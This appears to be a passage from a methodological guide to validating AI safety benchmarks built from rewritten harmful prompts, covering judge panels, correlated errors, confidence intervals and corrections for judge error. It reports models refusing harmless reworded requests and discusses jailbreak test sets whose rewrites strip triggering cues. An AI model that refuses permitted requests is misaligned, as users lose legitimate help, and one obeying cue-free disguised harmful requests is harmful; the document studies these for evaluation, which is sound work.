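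*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared labels for prompts with labels for answers, using 41,944 answers from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts. The two labels matched for only 50.5% of the prompt-answer pairs, barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.06). About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 8.5% drew a harmful answer from any model, so most mismatches were safe answers to malicious prompts. Definitions also contributed to the mismatches, because in two of the four source collections "malicious" means that the prompt tries to override the model's instructions, which is different from asking for help with a crime.

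Models refuse some harmless requests and give safe answers to many harmful ones, so a team can't validate its items by looking at the answers. A well-tested answer judge isn't automatically a good item judge either. The answer judge Mishra and colleagues used agreed with one human annotator on 95% of a sample of 1,050 pairs and with another on 93%, but it had only judged whether the answers complied with a malicious intent.

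### Cues, hindsight and refusals

A judge that relies on triggering cues may label the faithful rewrite harmless because it contains no word like "fake". The text guards in Karne and Balaji's robot study missed nearly all of the implied harm, probably for this reason. If a team discards every item such a judge labels harmless, it will lose its subtlest rewrites. The blunt ones that remain will mostly test whether models recognise criminal vocabulary, which is the problem the rewriting was supposed to solve.

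A judge that has seen the original can make the opposite mistake and label a harmless rewrite "harmful". The request for a sample letter looks like the first step of a forgery when "fake a reference" appears a few lines above it. Human readers have the same difficulty, but it is easier to deal with in a model, which can judge the rewrite in a new session with no memory of the original. The team can show the model the rewrite alone in one session and both texts in another. If the label changes to "harmful" only when the original appears, either the rewrite has lost the harm or the judge overlooked a clue when it saw the rewrite alone, and a person should read the item.

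Sometimes a judge refuses to label an item or returns nothing usable. Mishra and colleagues dropped only 56 of their 42,000 planned pairs because the judge gave no clear label. About half of their prompts were benign, so refusals could be more common in a set that contains only serious crimes. Those refusals would probably fall on the worst items, so dropping them would make the set milder. A program that treats any reply without the word "yes" as a "no" will also record a refusal as a judgment that the rewrite lost its intent.

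Having a model judge its own rewrites is risky for a different reason. If it misinterpreted the original task as a request for a sample letter when rewriting it, it will probably miss the error when grading the rewrite. In Zhu's study, one model both wrote and judged the rewrites, and the model that wrote Song and Qi's rewrites also cast one of the three votes on them. Uppaal and colleagues reduced this risk by using models from different companies for writing and judging.

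Judges also disagree about which requests are safe. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six models to sort requests into safe, dual-use and unsafe. Of 56 requests about subjects such as violence, self-harm and crime, no judge called more than about 7% safe. For 300 requests for automated decisions about people or advice in regulated fields such as finance, the share called safe ranged from 13% to 81% depending on the judge. The judge with the lowest share called most of these requests dual-use. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was right. But a team that uses a single judge for items about financial advice could end up with a very different benchmark depending on which model it picks.

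### The arithmetic of a three-judge vote

Suppose each of three judges mislabels 10% of the items, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two judges err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028

If three judges each mislabel 10% of items and their errors are independent, a majority vote reduces the error rate to 2.8%. But if all three err on the same items, the majority still errs on 10%. It can even do worse than a single judge. Suppose that out of 100 items, judges A and B both mislabel five, A and C another five, and B and C five more. Each judge mislabels ten items, and the majority mislabels 15.

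Real judges share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. They measured the correlation between the judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. It was 0.56 on a general set and 0.60 on a set about safety. They then expressed the panel's information as a number of independent votes:

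effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation. With r = 0.56, three judges are worth 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 votes. As a rough illustration, suppose that judges with a 10% error rate give one shared verdict on 56% of the items and decide independently on the rest. Their majority would err on 0.56 × 10% + 0.44 × 2.8%, or about 6.8%.

Other studies have found that combining model judges' votes adds little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is quite close to asking whether a rewrite still implies the original crime. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether answers were correct, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models.

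| Task | Judges | Accuracy of a single judge | Accuracy of the majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the better answer, general (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 92% (average) | 93% |
| Choosing the better answer, safety (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 71% (average) | 68% |
| Relation between two sentences, first set (Kohli) | 9 | 71.8% (best) | 72.0% |
| Relation between two sentences, second set (Kohli) | 9 | 84.2% (best) | 77.7% |
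| Correctness of answers (*SLMJury*) | 3 | 89.55% (best) | 89.61% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 90.5% (best) | 84.3% |

None of these tasks involves rewritten crimes, so the table doesn't give the error rate of a vote on intent preservation. Still, the legal result suggests that a panel may be unreliable at checking whether an act is illegal. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models on a panel could all misunderstand an element of an offence in the same way and unanimously approve a lawful task.

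Unanimous agreement among model judges is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would almost never have all been wrong together.

Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that on the general set, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of models from one company (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. On the safety set, adding five small models to six leading ones raised the majority vote's accuracy from 67% to 71%, but on the general set, the three leading models did better by themselves than the mixed panel.

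A team can also require unanimous approval. With three independent judges, each with a 10% error rate, only 0.1% of the bad rewrites would pass, but 27% of the good ones would fail (1 − 0.9³ = 0.271). This loss may be acceptable because new rewrites are easy to produce, but the rejected good rewrites will probably include many of the subtle ones.

### How often people confirm a judge's approval

People upheld between 82% and 87% of the approvals they checked in Song and Qi's study, in Chen and colleagues' top-scoring group, and under Karne and Balaji's least explicit instructions. The tasks were very different, so these figures may be close by coincidence. Still, a team that relies on approvals alone should expect some of its items to be bad.

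Model judges give better results on blunt material. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had a model without safety training write 2,500 answers to harmful questions, and kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation model flagged. Two annotators read 400 of these and, after discussing their differences, agreed that all 400 were harmful.

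The annotators checked only texts that the moderation model had flagged, so their check could reveal false alarms but not harmful texts the model had missed. Even if hundreds of the 1,143 unflagged texts had been harmful, the result would have been the same. Chu and colleagues also tested several detectors on 600 other answers that humans had labeled, which could reveal both kinds of error. The better detectors were right about 80% of the time.

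For rewrites, the equivalent mistake is to have people read only those the judge approved. This can show how many bad rewrites got into the benchmark, but not how many good ones the judge rejected.

### Leaving the hard cases to people

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts*, found that popular test sets contained many prompts that were unsuitable for their purposes. Some were benign, and others were "non-obvious" harmful prompts, which don't reliably trigger a model's safeguards. The team devised a method called MDH to find these prompts. Model judges label the clear cases, and people label the rest.

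MDH first removes every category in which a judge rates most prompts as benign, such as requests for financial advice. Six judges then score each remaining prompt from 0 (no malicious intent) to 10 (fully malicious). Three are commercial chat models and three are versions of Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers. A prompt counts as harmful if at least four of the six judges give it 8 or more, or if at least two of the commercial models do. It counts as safe only if all six give it 2 or less. A person labels the rest. The Llama Guard votes alone are never enough to decide a label, because the models' similar training makes those votes partly redundant.

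To test the method, the team labelled four collections by hand. MDH found 53 of the 55 non-obvious prompts, and people had to read 81 of the 1,155 prompts that went to a vote, or 7%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 95% accuracy with about 10% human effort. For prompts, the 95% is the share of non-obvious ones that MDH found, counting any that it passed to a person, so it measures the judges and people together.

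| Collection | Prompts | In removed categories | Non-obvious | Both together (calculated) | Removed or rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeBench | 500 | 150 | 7 | 31% | 37.6% |
| QuestionSet | 390 | 120 | 22 | 36% | 43.3% |
| JailbreakStudy | 40 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 32.5% |
| BeaverTails | 700 | 200 | 23 | 32% | 55.7% |
| MaliciousEducator | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column, which is the team's own summary, probably overstates the share of unsuitable prompts because it includes every prompt that scored below 8 with any one commercial judge. The team rewrote those prompts too, to make the sets more malicious. The calculated column leaves them out, but it is too low for BeaverTails, which also contained prompts that a model could answer harmlessly, such as questions about its own experiences. In both columns, every prompt in a removed category counts as benign, although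 nobody checked them one by one. Even so, about a third of the prompts in each of the three largest collections seem to have been unsuitable before anyone tried to disguise them.

MDH would need changes before it could check rewritten items. A faithful rewrite has no triggering cues, so it is meant to be non-obvious. MDH would flag the best rewrites as defects, and someone following the team's procedure would then make them blunt again. A benchmark builder could keep the split between clear votes and human review, but would have to ask the judges whether the criminal purpose is still there instead of how malicious the prompt is.

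### Why WebDojo's perfect score proves little

Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, created WebDojo, a benchmark for agents that use websites. It has 70 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods, and 70 benign tasks with similar instructions. To verify the tasks, the team gave GPT-4o each instruction with the code of the first web page and asked it to explain its reasoning and answer "benign" or "harmful". GPT-4o's answers matched the intended labels for all 140 tasks.

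Because the test included benign tasks, a judge that called everything harmful would have failed half of it. The test was still easy, because the harmful web instructions that Hahm and colleagues print as examples include insults, threats and file names that explicitly refer to a crime. A judge that only looked for triggering cues might have done almost as well. A perfect score on openly harmful tasks is therefore weak evidence of how the same judge would handle rewrites without cues.

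The team reports no human labels for this check, so the result shows only that one model agreed with the people who wrote the tasks, and both could be wrong about the same task. The team also told the judge to count biased, offensive and sexual content as harmful, and ended the instruction by asking whether the agent was "allowed" to perform the task. A "harmful" label could therefore mean that the task was illegal or merely unpleasant. The check does support the modest claim that the two sets are easy to tell apart.

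A harder test would use pairs that differ in a single fact. For example, deleting "He's refused to give me one, so make it sound like him" from the faithful rewrite and changing "in my last landlord's name" to "for my last landlord to sign" removes the forgery. A judge that labels both versions correctly without seeing the original has shown that it can find the relevant fact.

### Dividing the work

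| Situation | Who should decide |
| --- | --- |
| The harm is explicit, and judges of different kinds agree with and without the original | The judges, with people reading a random sample |
| The judges disagree, or one gives no usable label | A person |
| The label changes once the judge sees the original | A person, who reads the rewrite first |
| The rewrite only implies the harm | People, for as many items as the team can afford |
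| The outcome depends on a licence, consent or local law | A lawyer |

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) applied a similar division of labour to 150 recorded attempts at computer tasks. Two models from different companies independently labelled all 150. People then reviewed the 74 on which the models disagreed and 30 of the 76 on which they agreed. The other 46 kept the label the models had agreed on. Reviewing some of the agreements was important because people can't find mistakes the models share by reading only the disagreements. People still read 104 of the 150 attempts, so the models saved them only a modest amount of work.

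To calibrate a judge, a team needs human labels for a random sample of both approved and rejected rewrites, from readers who don't know the judge's verdicts. Suppose people read 100 of each and find that 12 of the approved rewrites had lost the harm, while 30 of the rejected ones were faithful. The team can study these 42 mistakes, perhaps discover that the judge overlooks missing consent, and change the instruction or the cutoff. It then has to test the new version on new items, since a judge adjusted to one sample will do well on that sample. The team can also use such counts to correct the preservation rate for the judge's errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend also using a small trusted set to choose the voting rule before applying it to new data.

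The sample should cover each category of harm separately, because an overall average can hide large differences between categories. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on SafeBench, GPT-4o flagged 92% of the prompts in the ordinary harmful categories but only 12% of those about adult content.

The choice of human readers also affects the calibration, because calibrating a judge against a single reader mostly fits it to that reader's standards. Mishra and colleagues had two annotators label the same 1,050 pairs, and one called 161 of them harmful while the other called 103 harmful. The model judge flagged 163, almost the same number as the first annotator but nearly 60% more than the second.

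## Estimating the share of items that stay harmful

Suppose a method produces 1,000 rewrites, of which 700 keep the harmful intent and 300 lose it. Model judges then accept 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, so 630 rewrites that keep the intent and 90 that lose it pass. The preservation rate is 70% among all the rewrites but 87.5% among those that passed. If the team publishes only the items with the best scores, the rate in the benchmark may be higher still. A paper that reported 87.5% as the method's success rate would overstate it by 17.5 percentage points.

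The same distinction applies to Song and Qi's tasks from court records:

| Set of rewrites | Number | What its preservation rate describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All that the judges checked | 978 | The rewriting method |
| Those that passed | 836 | The method and the filter together |
| Tasks in the published test | 300 | The items behind the scores |

In the human check of the 836 rewrites, 26 of the 30 examined kept the illegal intent. If the 300 test tasks are a random sample of the 836, about 260 of them keep the intent. This rate does not apply directly to the multi-turn tests, because Song and Qi gave their simulated malicious user the original crimes in those tests instead of the neutral rewrites.

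### How much 30 labels can tell

The share in the sample is 26/30, or 87%, but another 30 rewrites would probably have given a slightly different figure. The usual textbook interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here runs from 75% to 99%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against this formula for small samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when every label is the same. The reviewers found all 30 originals illegal, so the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%.

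One of the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share in the sample, n is the number of labels and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 26 of 30 it runs from about 70% to 95%. Between roughly 590 and 790 of the 836 accepted rewrites would therefore have kept the intent. The "exact" interval is slightly wider, at 69% to 96%, and Bowyer and colleagues consider that method too cautious in practice.

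These intervals account only for sampling error. If knowing the original crime made the reviewers too willing to judge items still harmful, the intervals are too high, and a larger sample with the same reviewers would only narrow them around the wrong value.

The reviewers found no harmless rewrites in their sample of 30, but some of the 836 accepted rewrites could still be harmless. If a share h of the accepted rewrites were harmless, the chance of seeing none in 30 would be (1 − h)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when h is about 9.5%, which is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. The result is therefore compatible with nearly 80 harmless items among the 836. To bring the bound below 1%, people would have to read 299 rewrites without finding a harmless one.

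A team can estimate in advance how many labels it needs:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

| Margin at a rate of 87% | Labels needed |
| --- | --- |
| ±10 points | 44 |
| ±5 points | 174 |
| ±3 points | 483 |
| ±2 points | 1,087 |

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of rewrites. If the team only wants to describe a fixed set, it needs fewer labels, because each one leaves fewer items in the set unchecked. A margin of 5 points then requires about 144 labels for the 836 tasks or 110 for the 300. At three minutes per label, three readers labeling all 144 items would need about 22 hours combined.

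### The rewrites that the judges rejected

Song and Qi report no human labels for the 142 rejected rewrites, so the share of all 978 that stay harmful could be anywhere from 74% to 89%, as calculated earlier. Labeling more accepted rewrites wouldn't narrow this range, because its width comes entirely from the rejected ones. The range also leaves out sampling error. Using the two ends of the Wilson interval for accepted rewrites, instead of 87%, widens it to between 60% and 95%.

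Labels for both groups would narrow the range. In the earlier calibration example, with 100 rewrites from each group, 88 of the accepted ones and 30 of the rejected ones kept the intent. With the same results here, the estimate for all 978 would be

(0.88 × 836 + 0.30 × 142) / 978 ≈ 80%

with a margin of about 6 points. It would be wrong to pool the labels and report 118 out of 200, or 59%, because rejected rewrites make up half of this sample but only 15% of the full set.

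Splitting the same 200 labels into 160 accepted and 40 rejected rewrites would reduce the margin to just under 5 points, since most of the rewrites are in the accepted group. An equal split is still better for learning which good rewrites the judges tend to reject.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

A team may have a model judge's labels for thousands of rewrites but human labels for only a few. The pass rate is then precise, but it includes rewrites that lost the harmful intent and that the judge wrongly accepted. Correcting it requires the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of intent-preserving rewrites it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of rewrites without the intent that it rejects.

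Suppose people label a random sample of 120 of the 978 rewrites (these numbers are invented):

| | Judge accepted | Judge rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **People found the intent** | 95 | 5 |
| **People found that it was lost** | 8 | 12 |

The sensitivity is 95/100, or 0.95, and the specificity is 12/20, or 0.60. If the true preservation rate is θ, the judge should accept

pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

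Solving for θ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a pass rate of 85.5%, the estimated share of good rewrites is (0.855 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.455 / 0.55, or about 83%. If about 809 of the 978 rewrites are good, the judge would accept 769 of them, along with 68 of the 169 bad ones. The total of 837 matches the 836 that passed, apart from rounding.

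In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to model judges. They show that the raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. For this judge the threshold is 89%, so if 95% of the rewrites in a set kept the intent, the raw pass rate would be too low.

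Nobody has published the sensitivity and specificity of Song and Qi's panel, but their human check allows a rough calculation. If 87% of the accepted rewrites were good and the panel's sensitivity was 0.95, its specificity would have been only about 0.48, and the preservation rate among all 978 rewrites would be 78%.

A single agreement figure can't replace the two error rates. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for audio models, had people label 500 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with 91% of their labels. It caught 183 of the 186 unsafe answers (98%) but also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, so its specificity was 86%. This judge assessed answers rather than rewrites, but a judge of rewrites can have equally uneven error rates.

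### When the correction breaks down

Here is the corrected rate for a pass rate of 85.5% and other assumptions about the judge:

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.90 | Sensitivity 0.95 | Sensitivity 1.00 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 55% | 37% | 28% |
| 0.40 | 85% | 73% | 64% |
| 0.60 | 91% | 83% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 94% | 87% | 82% |

Specificity is usually less certain than sensitivity, because most rewrites in a decent set are good and a random sample contains few bad ones. The sample of 120 contained only 20 bad rewrites, so the specificity estimate of 12 out of 20 has a Wilson interval of 39% to 78%. Varying specificity alone across that interval moves the corrected rate from 72% to 87%.

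Lee's team combines all the sources of error in one formula. Before some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × s₀(1 − s₀)/m₀ + θ² × s₁(1 − s₁)/m₁] / (s₀ + s₁ − 1)²

where p is the pass rate among n rewrites that only the judge has labelled, s₀ is the specificity, s₁ is the sensitivity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good rewrites in the human sample. In the example the 95% interval runs from 72% to 93%. The 120 human labels by themselves, 100 good and 20 bad, also give 83%, with an interval of 76% to 89%. The correction has therefore made the estimate less precise than if the team had ignored the judge.

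This is common with mediocre judges. Even with unlimited model labels and a true rate of 83%, a judge would need sensitivity and specificity of about 90% each for the correction to beat the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set.

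With very few labels, the correction can give impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the products that models recommend exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, describes a batch in which the judge flagged none of the 23 defects that human reviewers confirmed. No formula can recover those defects from the judge's verdicts. A judge that accepts every rewrite would cause the same problem, because its pass rate is 100% whether the rewrites are good or bad.

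The way a team picks the sample for human review also affects how it should calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In the earlier example of 100 accepted and 100 rejected rewrites, the judge had accepted 88 of the 118 good ones and rejected 70 of the 82 bad ones, for an apparent sensitivity of 75% and specificity of 85%. These figures give a corrected preservation rate of 118%, which is impossible. The sample overrepresents rejected rewrites, so the team first has to scale the counts up to the full 836 accepted and 142 rejected rewrites. This gives a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 50% and a corrected rate of 80%, the same as the direct calculation.

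A team could get more bad examples by removing a fact from good rewrites. But a crude deletion may be easier for the judge to spot than the mistakes a rewriting model makes, which would make the judge seem more reliable than it is.

### Using one judge for several sets

Reusing a judge's measured error rates on a new set of rewrites can make an estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a similar example, which compares two models' accuracy on biology questions. The first model was 4.8 points more accurate. When error rates measured on one model were used to correct a model judge's verdicts on both, the corrected estimate put the first model 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and both intervals excluded zero. The uncorrected verdicts also put the first model behind, but by only about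 12 points.

Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 and recommends measuring it separately for each model. The judges were much better at grading one model's answers (J of 0.38 to 0.53) than the other's (0.09 to 0.18). J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen fraction, and dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. In the invented example above, J is 0.55, so errors nearly double.

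For rewrites, the equivalent mistake is to measure a judge's accuracy on one rewriting method and use the result to compare two methods. Rewrites that state the facts of the crime are probably easier to judge than rewrites that only hint at them. The judge could therefore rank the methods in the wrong order, and correcting the results with the measured accuracy could make the error worse.

The judge's error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the pass rate. *Catching One in Five* combined a detection rate for types of defect with a flagging rate for individual conversation turns, so it describes its corrected figures only as rough illustrations. Similarly, a judge's accuracy at deciding whether two requests involve the same act shouldn't be used as its accuracy at deciding whether a rewrite keeps all of the intent.

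### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced it in 2023 for combining a large number of machine predictions with a small number of trusted labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, apply it to model judges. The calculation has three steps:

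1. Find the judge's pass rate on the rewrites that nobody has labelled.
2. On the labelled rewrites, find how much higher the judge's pass rate is than the human one.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first.

In the example, the judge accepted 733 of the 858 unlabelled rewrites, or 85.4%. In the sample of 120, it accepted 103, while people found the intent in 100, so it overestimated the share by 3/120, or 2.5 points. Subtracting this from 85.4% gives an estimate of about 83%.

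A refinement called PPI++ trusts the judge only as far as it has earned:

θ = human rate in the sample + λ × (pass rate on the unlabelled rewrites − pass rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's verdicts predict the human labels. If the verdicts don't help predict the labels, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. In the example, the best value of λ is about 0.55.

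| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 human labels alone | 83% | 76–89% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 83% | 72–93% |
| PPI | 83% | 77–89% |
| PPI++ | 83% | 78–89% |

The order of the intervals fits the theory. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that no method does better than PPI++ when there are two labels and the human sample is random. PPI++ is still only a modest improvement on using human labels alone, since it gives 120 labels the precision of about 170, and a better judge would save more work.

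With two labels, simple arithmetic gives almost the same answer as PPI++. People found the intent in 95 of the 103 accepted rewrites in the sample (92%) and in 5 of the 17 rejected ones (29%). Applying these shares to all 836 accepted and 142 rejected rewrites gives 83.1%, the same as PPI++ to one decimal place. A team unsure about the PPI++ formulas can do this calculation in a spreadsheet.

PPI needs a random sample of the set being measured, or one with known sampling rates that the team can correct for. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of good items from the rest, as an older sample might. The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle that difference as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but Fiedler's biology example shows how badly the correction can fail when they change. Labelling a new random sample is usually safer.

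Neither method can improve the estimate from Song and Qi's 30 labels, because the panel gave all 30 items the same verdict. The panel's individual votes might help. If people found the intent in nearly all the rewrites accepted unanimously but in only half of those accepted two to one, a team could use the number of each in the full set to get a more precise rate.

### Several rewrites of one original

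Most of these formulas treat each rewrite as independent evidence, but several rewrites of one original may all fail for the same reason, such as a summary that left out the lack of consent.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of a mathematics test with 250 school problems, each in ten languages. A model that fails a problem in one language often fails it in others, and accounting for this made the standard error 1.88 times as large. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much information as 700 unrelated ones.

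A common approximation for the number of independent labels is

n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of rewrites per original and r is the correlation between their labels. It has the same form as the formula for a panel's effective votes. If people label three rewrites of each of ten originals and r is 0.5, the 30 labels are worth only 15. A preservation rate of 87% would then have a Wilson interval of about 62% to 96%. For a team that mainly wants to know the overall rate, it is better to label one rewrite each of 30 originals.

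When a benchmark already has groups, the team can use a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data and records how much the estimate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one for a classifier that looked for similar pairs in reviews of scientific papers. It resampled whole papers to keep related pairs together, and also varied the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time. For rewrites, the team would draw each original together with all its rewrites. The method still needs a reasonable number of originals. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, bootstrap intervals and intervals based on group-adjusted standard errors were both too narrow. A Bayesian model with a separate rate for each group did better.

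### Enabling rewrites and crime categories

A single preservation rate forces the team to count enabling rewrites as either good or bad. Publishing the three counts avoids this. Bowyer and colleagues describe a Bayesian method for results with several categories, which starts by treating every possible split as equally likely. For the 26, 4 and 0 in the human check, it gives:

| Label | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
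| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps the illegal intent | 26 | 82% | 67–93% |
| Enabling | 4 | 15% | 5–29% |
| Harmless | 0 | 3% | 0–11% |

The first estimate is below 87% because the starting assumption still affects it after only 30 labels. A few hundred labels would make that effect negligible.

Correcting a judge's errors is harder with three labels because the team has to know how often the judge gives each wrong label to each true type of rewrite, which is six error rates instead of two. People found no harmless rewrites in the sample of 30, so the team couldn't use it to estimate how often a judge mistakes a harmless rewrite for an enabling one. A team could settle for two corrections with two labels each, one that counts enabling rewrites as good and one that counts them as bad.

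The rate can also differ between crimes. Suppose 600 of 836 tasks involve fraud and 95% of them keep their harmful intent, while the other 236 involve threats and only 65% keep it. The overall rate is 87%, but more than a third of the items used to score a model on threats would no longer have that intent. A team that labelled equal numbers from both categories and took a simple average would report 80%.

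A small sample gives almost no information about any single category. If a team spreads 30 labels evenly over ten categories and all three labeled rewrites in one category keep the intent, the upper bound on the share that lost it is 63%. A team with many categories can label more items in the categories it wants to discuss, combine similar categories, or publish only the overall rate.

### What to report

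Some mistakes can't be detected from the published rate. In *Auditing the Audit* (2026), Li, Fan and Zhuang describe a bug in their own tests of safety benchmarks. Their program changed the format of the questions, but one of the scoring programs built its prompts from a part of the data that hadn't been changed. On two benchmarks, every "changed" prompt it built was identical to the original. A similar bug in a rewriting study would produce a perfect preservation rate, because an unchanged task keeps all of its harm.

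A benchmark paper should therefore report:

1. The set that the preservation rate describes, and the number of rewrites at every stage, including refusals and unexplained losses.
2. How the team chose the rewrites for human labelling, with separate results for accepted and rejected ones.
3. The number of rewrites with each label (intent kept, enabling or harmless), overall and by category.
4. A 95% interval and the method behind it, such as Wilson.
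5. The number of different originals in the sample, and whether the interval allows for several rewrites of the same one.
6. The judge's sensitivity and specificity, with the counts behind them, and whether the readers could see its verdicts.
7. The rate before and after any correction, the name of the correction, and the source of the human labels it uses.
8. The number of items without a usable label, and of rewrites identical to their originals in the prompt that the tested model reads.

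## What invalid items do to safety scores

Once a team knows roughly how many of its items are still harmful, it can work out how far the others distort a model's score. An item is invalid here if it no longer asks for harm. The observed compliance rate is a weighted average:

observed rate = v × h + (1 − v) × b

where v is the share of valid items, h is the model's compliance rate on those, and b is its compliance rate on the invalid ones. Solving for h gives

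h = (observed rate − (1 − v) × b) / v

In Song and Qi's human check, 13% of the items were invalid if enabling rewrites count as invalid. Suppose a benchmark has the same share of invalid items and a model answers all of them. If the model answers 50% of all items, it answers (0.50 − 0.13) / 0.87, or about 43%, of the harmful ones. If it answers 15% of all items, it answers (0.15 − 0.13) / 0.87, or about 2%, of the harmful ones. The invalid items inflate the 50% score modestly but account for nearly all of the 15% score.

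The observed rate is too high by (1 − v) × (b − h). The error is therefore largest for a model that behaves as developers want, refusing almost every harmful request and answering almost every harmless one. Invalid items also make models look more alike. One of these two models complies with the harmful items more than 18 times as often as the other, but its observed rate is just over three times as high.

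Nobody knows v, the share of valid items, exactly. The interval for Song and Qi's 30 labels ran from about 70% to 95%. If a model answers every invalid item, an observed rate of 50% corresponds to a rate between 29% and 47% on the harmful items over that range. An observed 15% corresponds to 11% if v is 95%, but it is impossible if v is below 85%, because the answers to invalid items alone would put the observed rate above 15%.

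A team can estimate b by giving the model harmless controls that resemble the rewrites. If the model answers 90% of the controls, an observed score of 15% implies a rate of about 4% on the harmful items.

### Credit for refusing harmless requests

If a model refuses an invalid item, the benchmark records a safe response, although the model has only turned away an ordinary user. Here is the compliance rate on harmful items, again with 13% of the items invalid:

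| Compliance on the invalid items | Observed rate of 15% | Observed rate of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2% | 43% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0% | 17% | 57% |

This error can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A helps with 5% of the harmful items and all of the harmless ones, while model B helps with 10% of the harmful items and 40% of the harmless ones. Their observed rates are 17% and 14%, so B looks safer, even though it helps with harmful items twice as often. Its observed rate is lower only because it refuses most of the harmless items.

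Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because of their wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, reworded 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a set designed to reveal unnecessary refusals. Each of the five models they tested answered some prompts in the original wording but refused them in at least one rewording. The share ranged from 6% for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to 18% for DeepSeek-V3.

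The judge's instructions can have the same effect as a refusal. As in the treasurer example, a judge that compares each answer with the original crime records no compliance when the model helps with a harmless rewrite. If such a judge makes no errors, invalid items add nothing to the observed rate whatever the model does, so b is effectively zero. An observed 15% then means 17% on the harmful items, and subtracting 13 points would move the estimate away from the true rate.

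### Ten models with and without triggering cues

Golchin and Wetter tested whether AdvBench and HarmBench measure safety or mostly measure reactions to triggering cues, using a judge tied to the original intent. They found that more than 45% of AdvBench items had a near-duplicate even at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies. HarmBench had fewer near-duplicates, but its share at a threshold of 0.85 was still 16%, compared with 3.5% in a sample of school mathematics problems of the same size.

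Duplicates make a model look safer if it refuses the repeated request and less safe if it complies. They also multiply an item writer's mistakes, since a harmless request that appears ten times adds ten invalid items.

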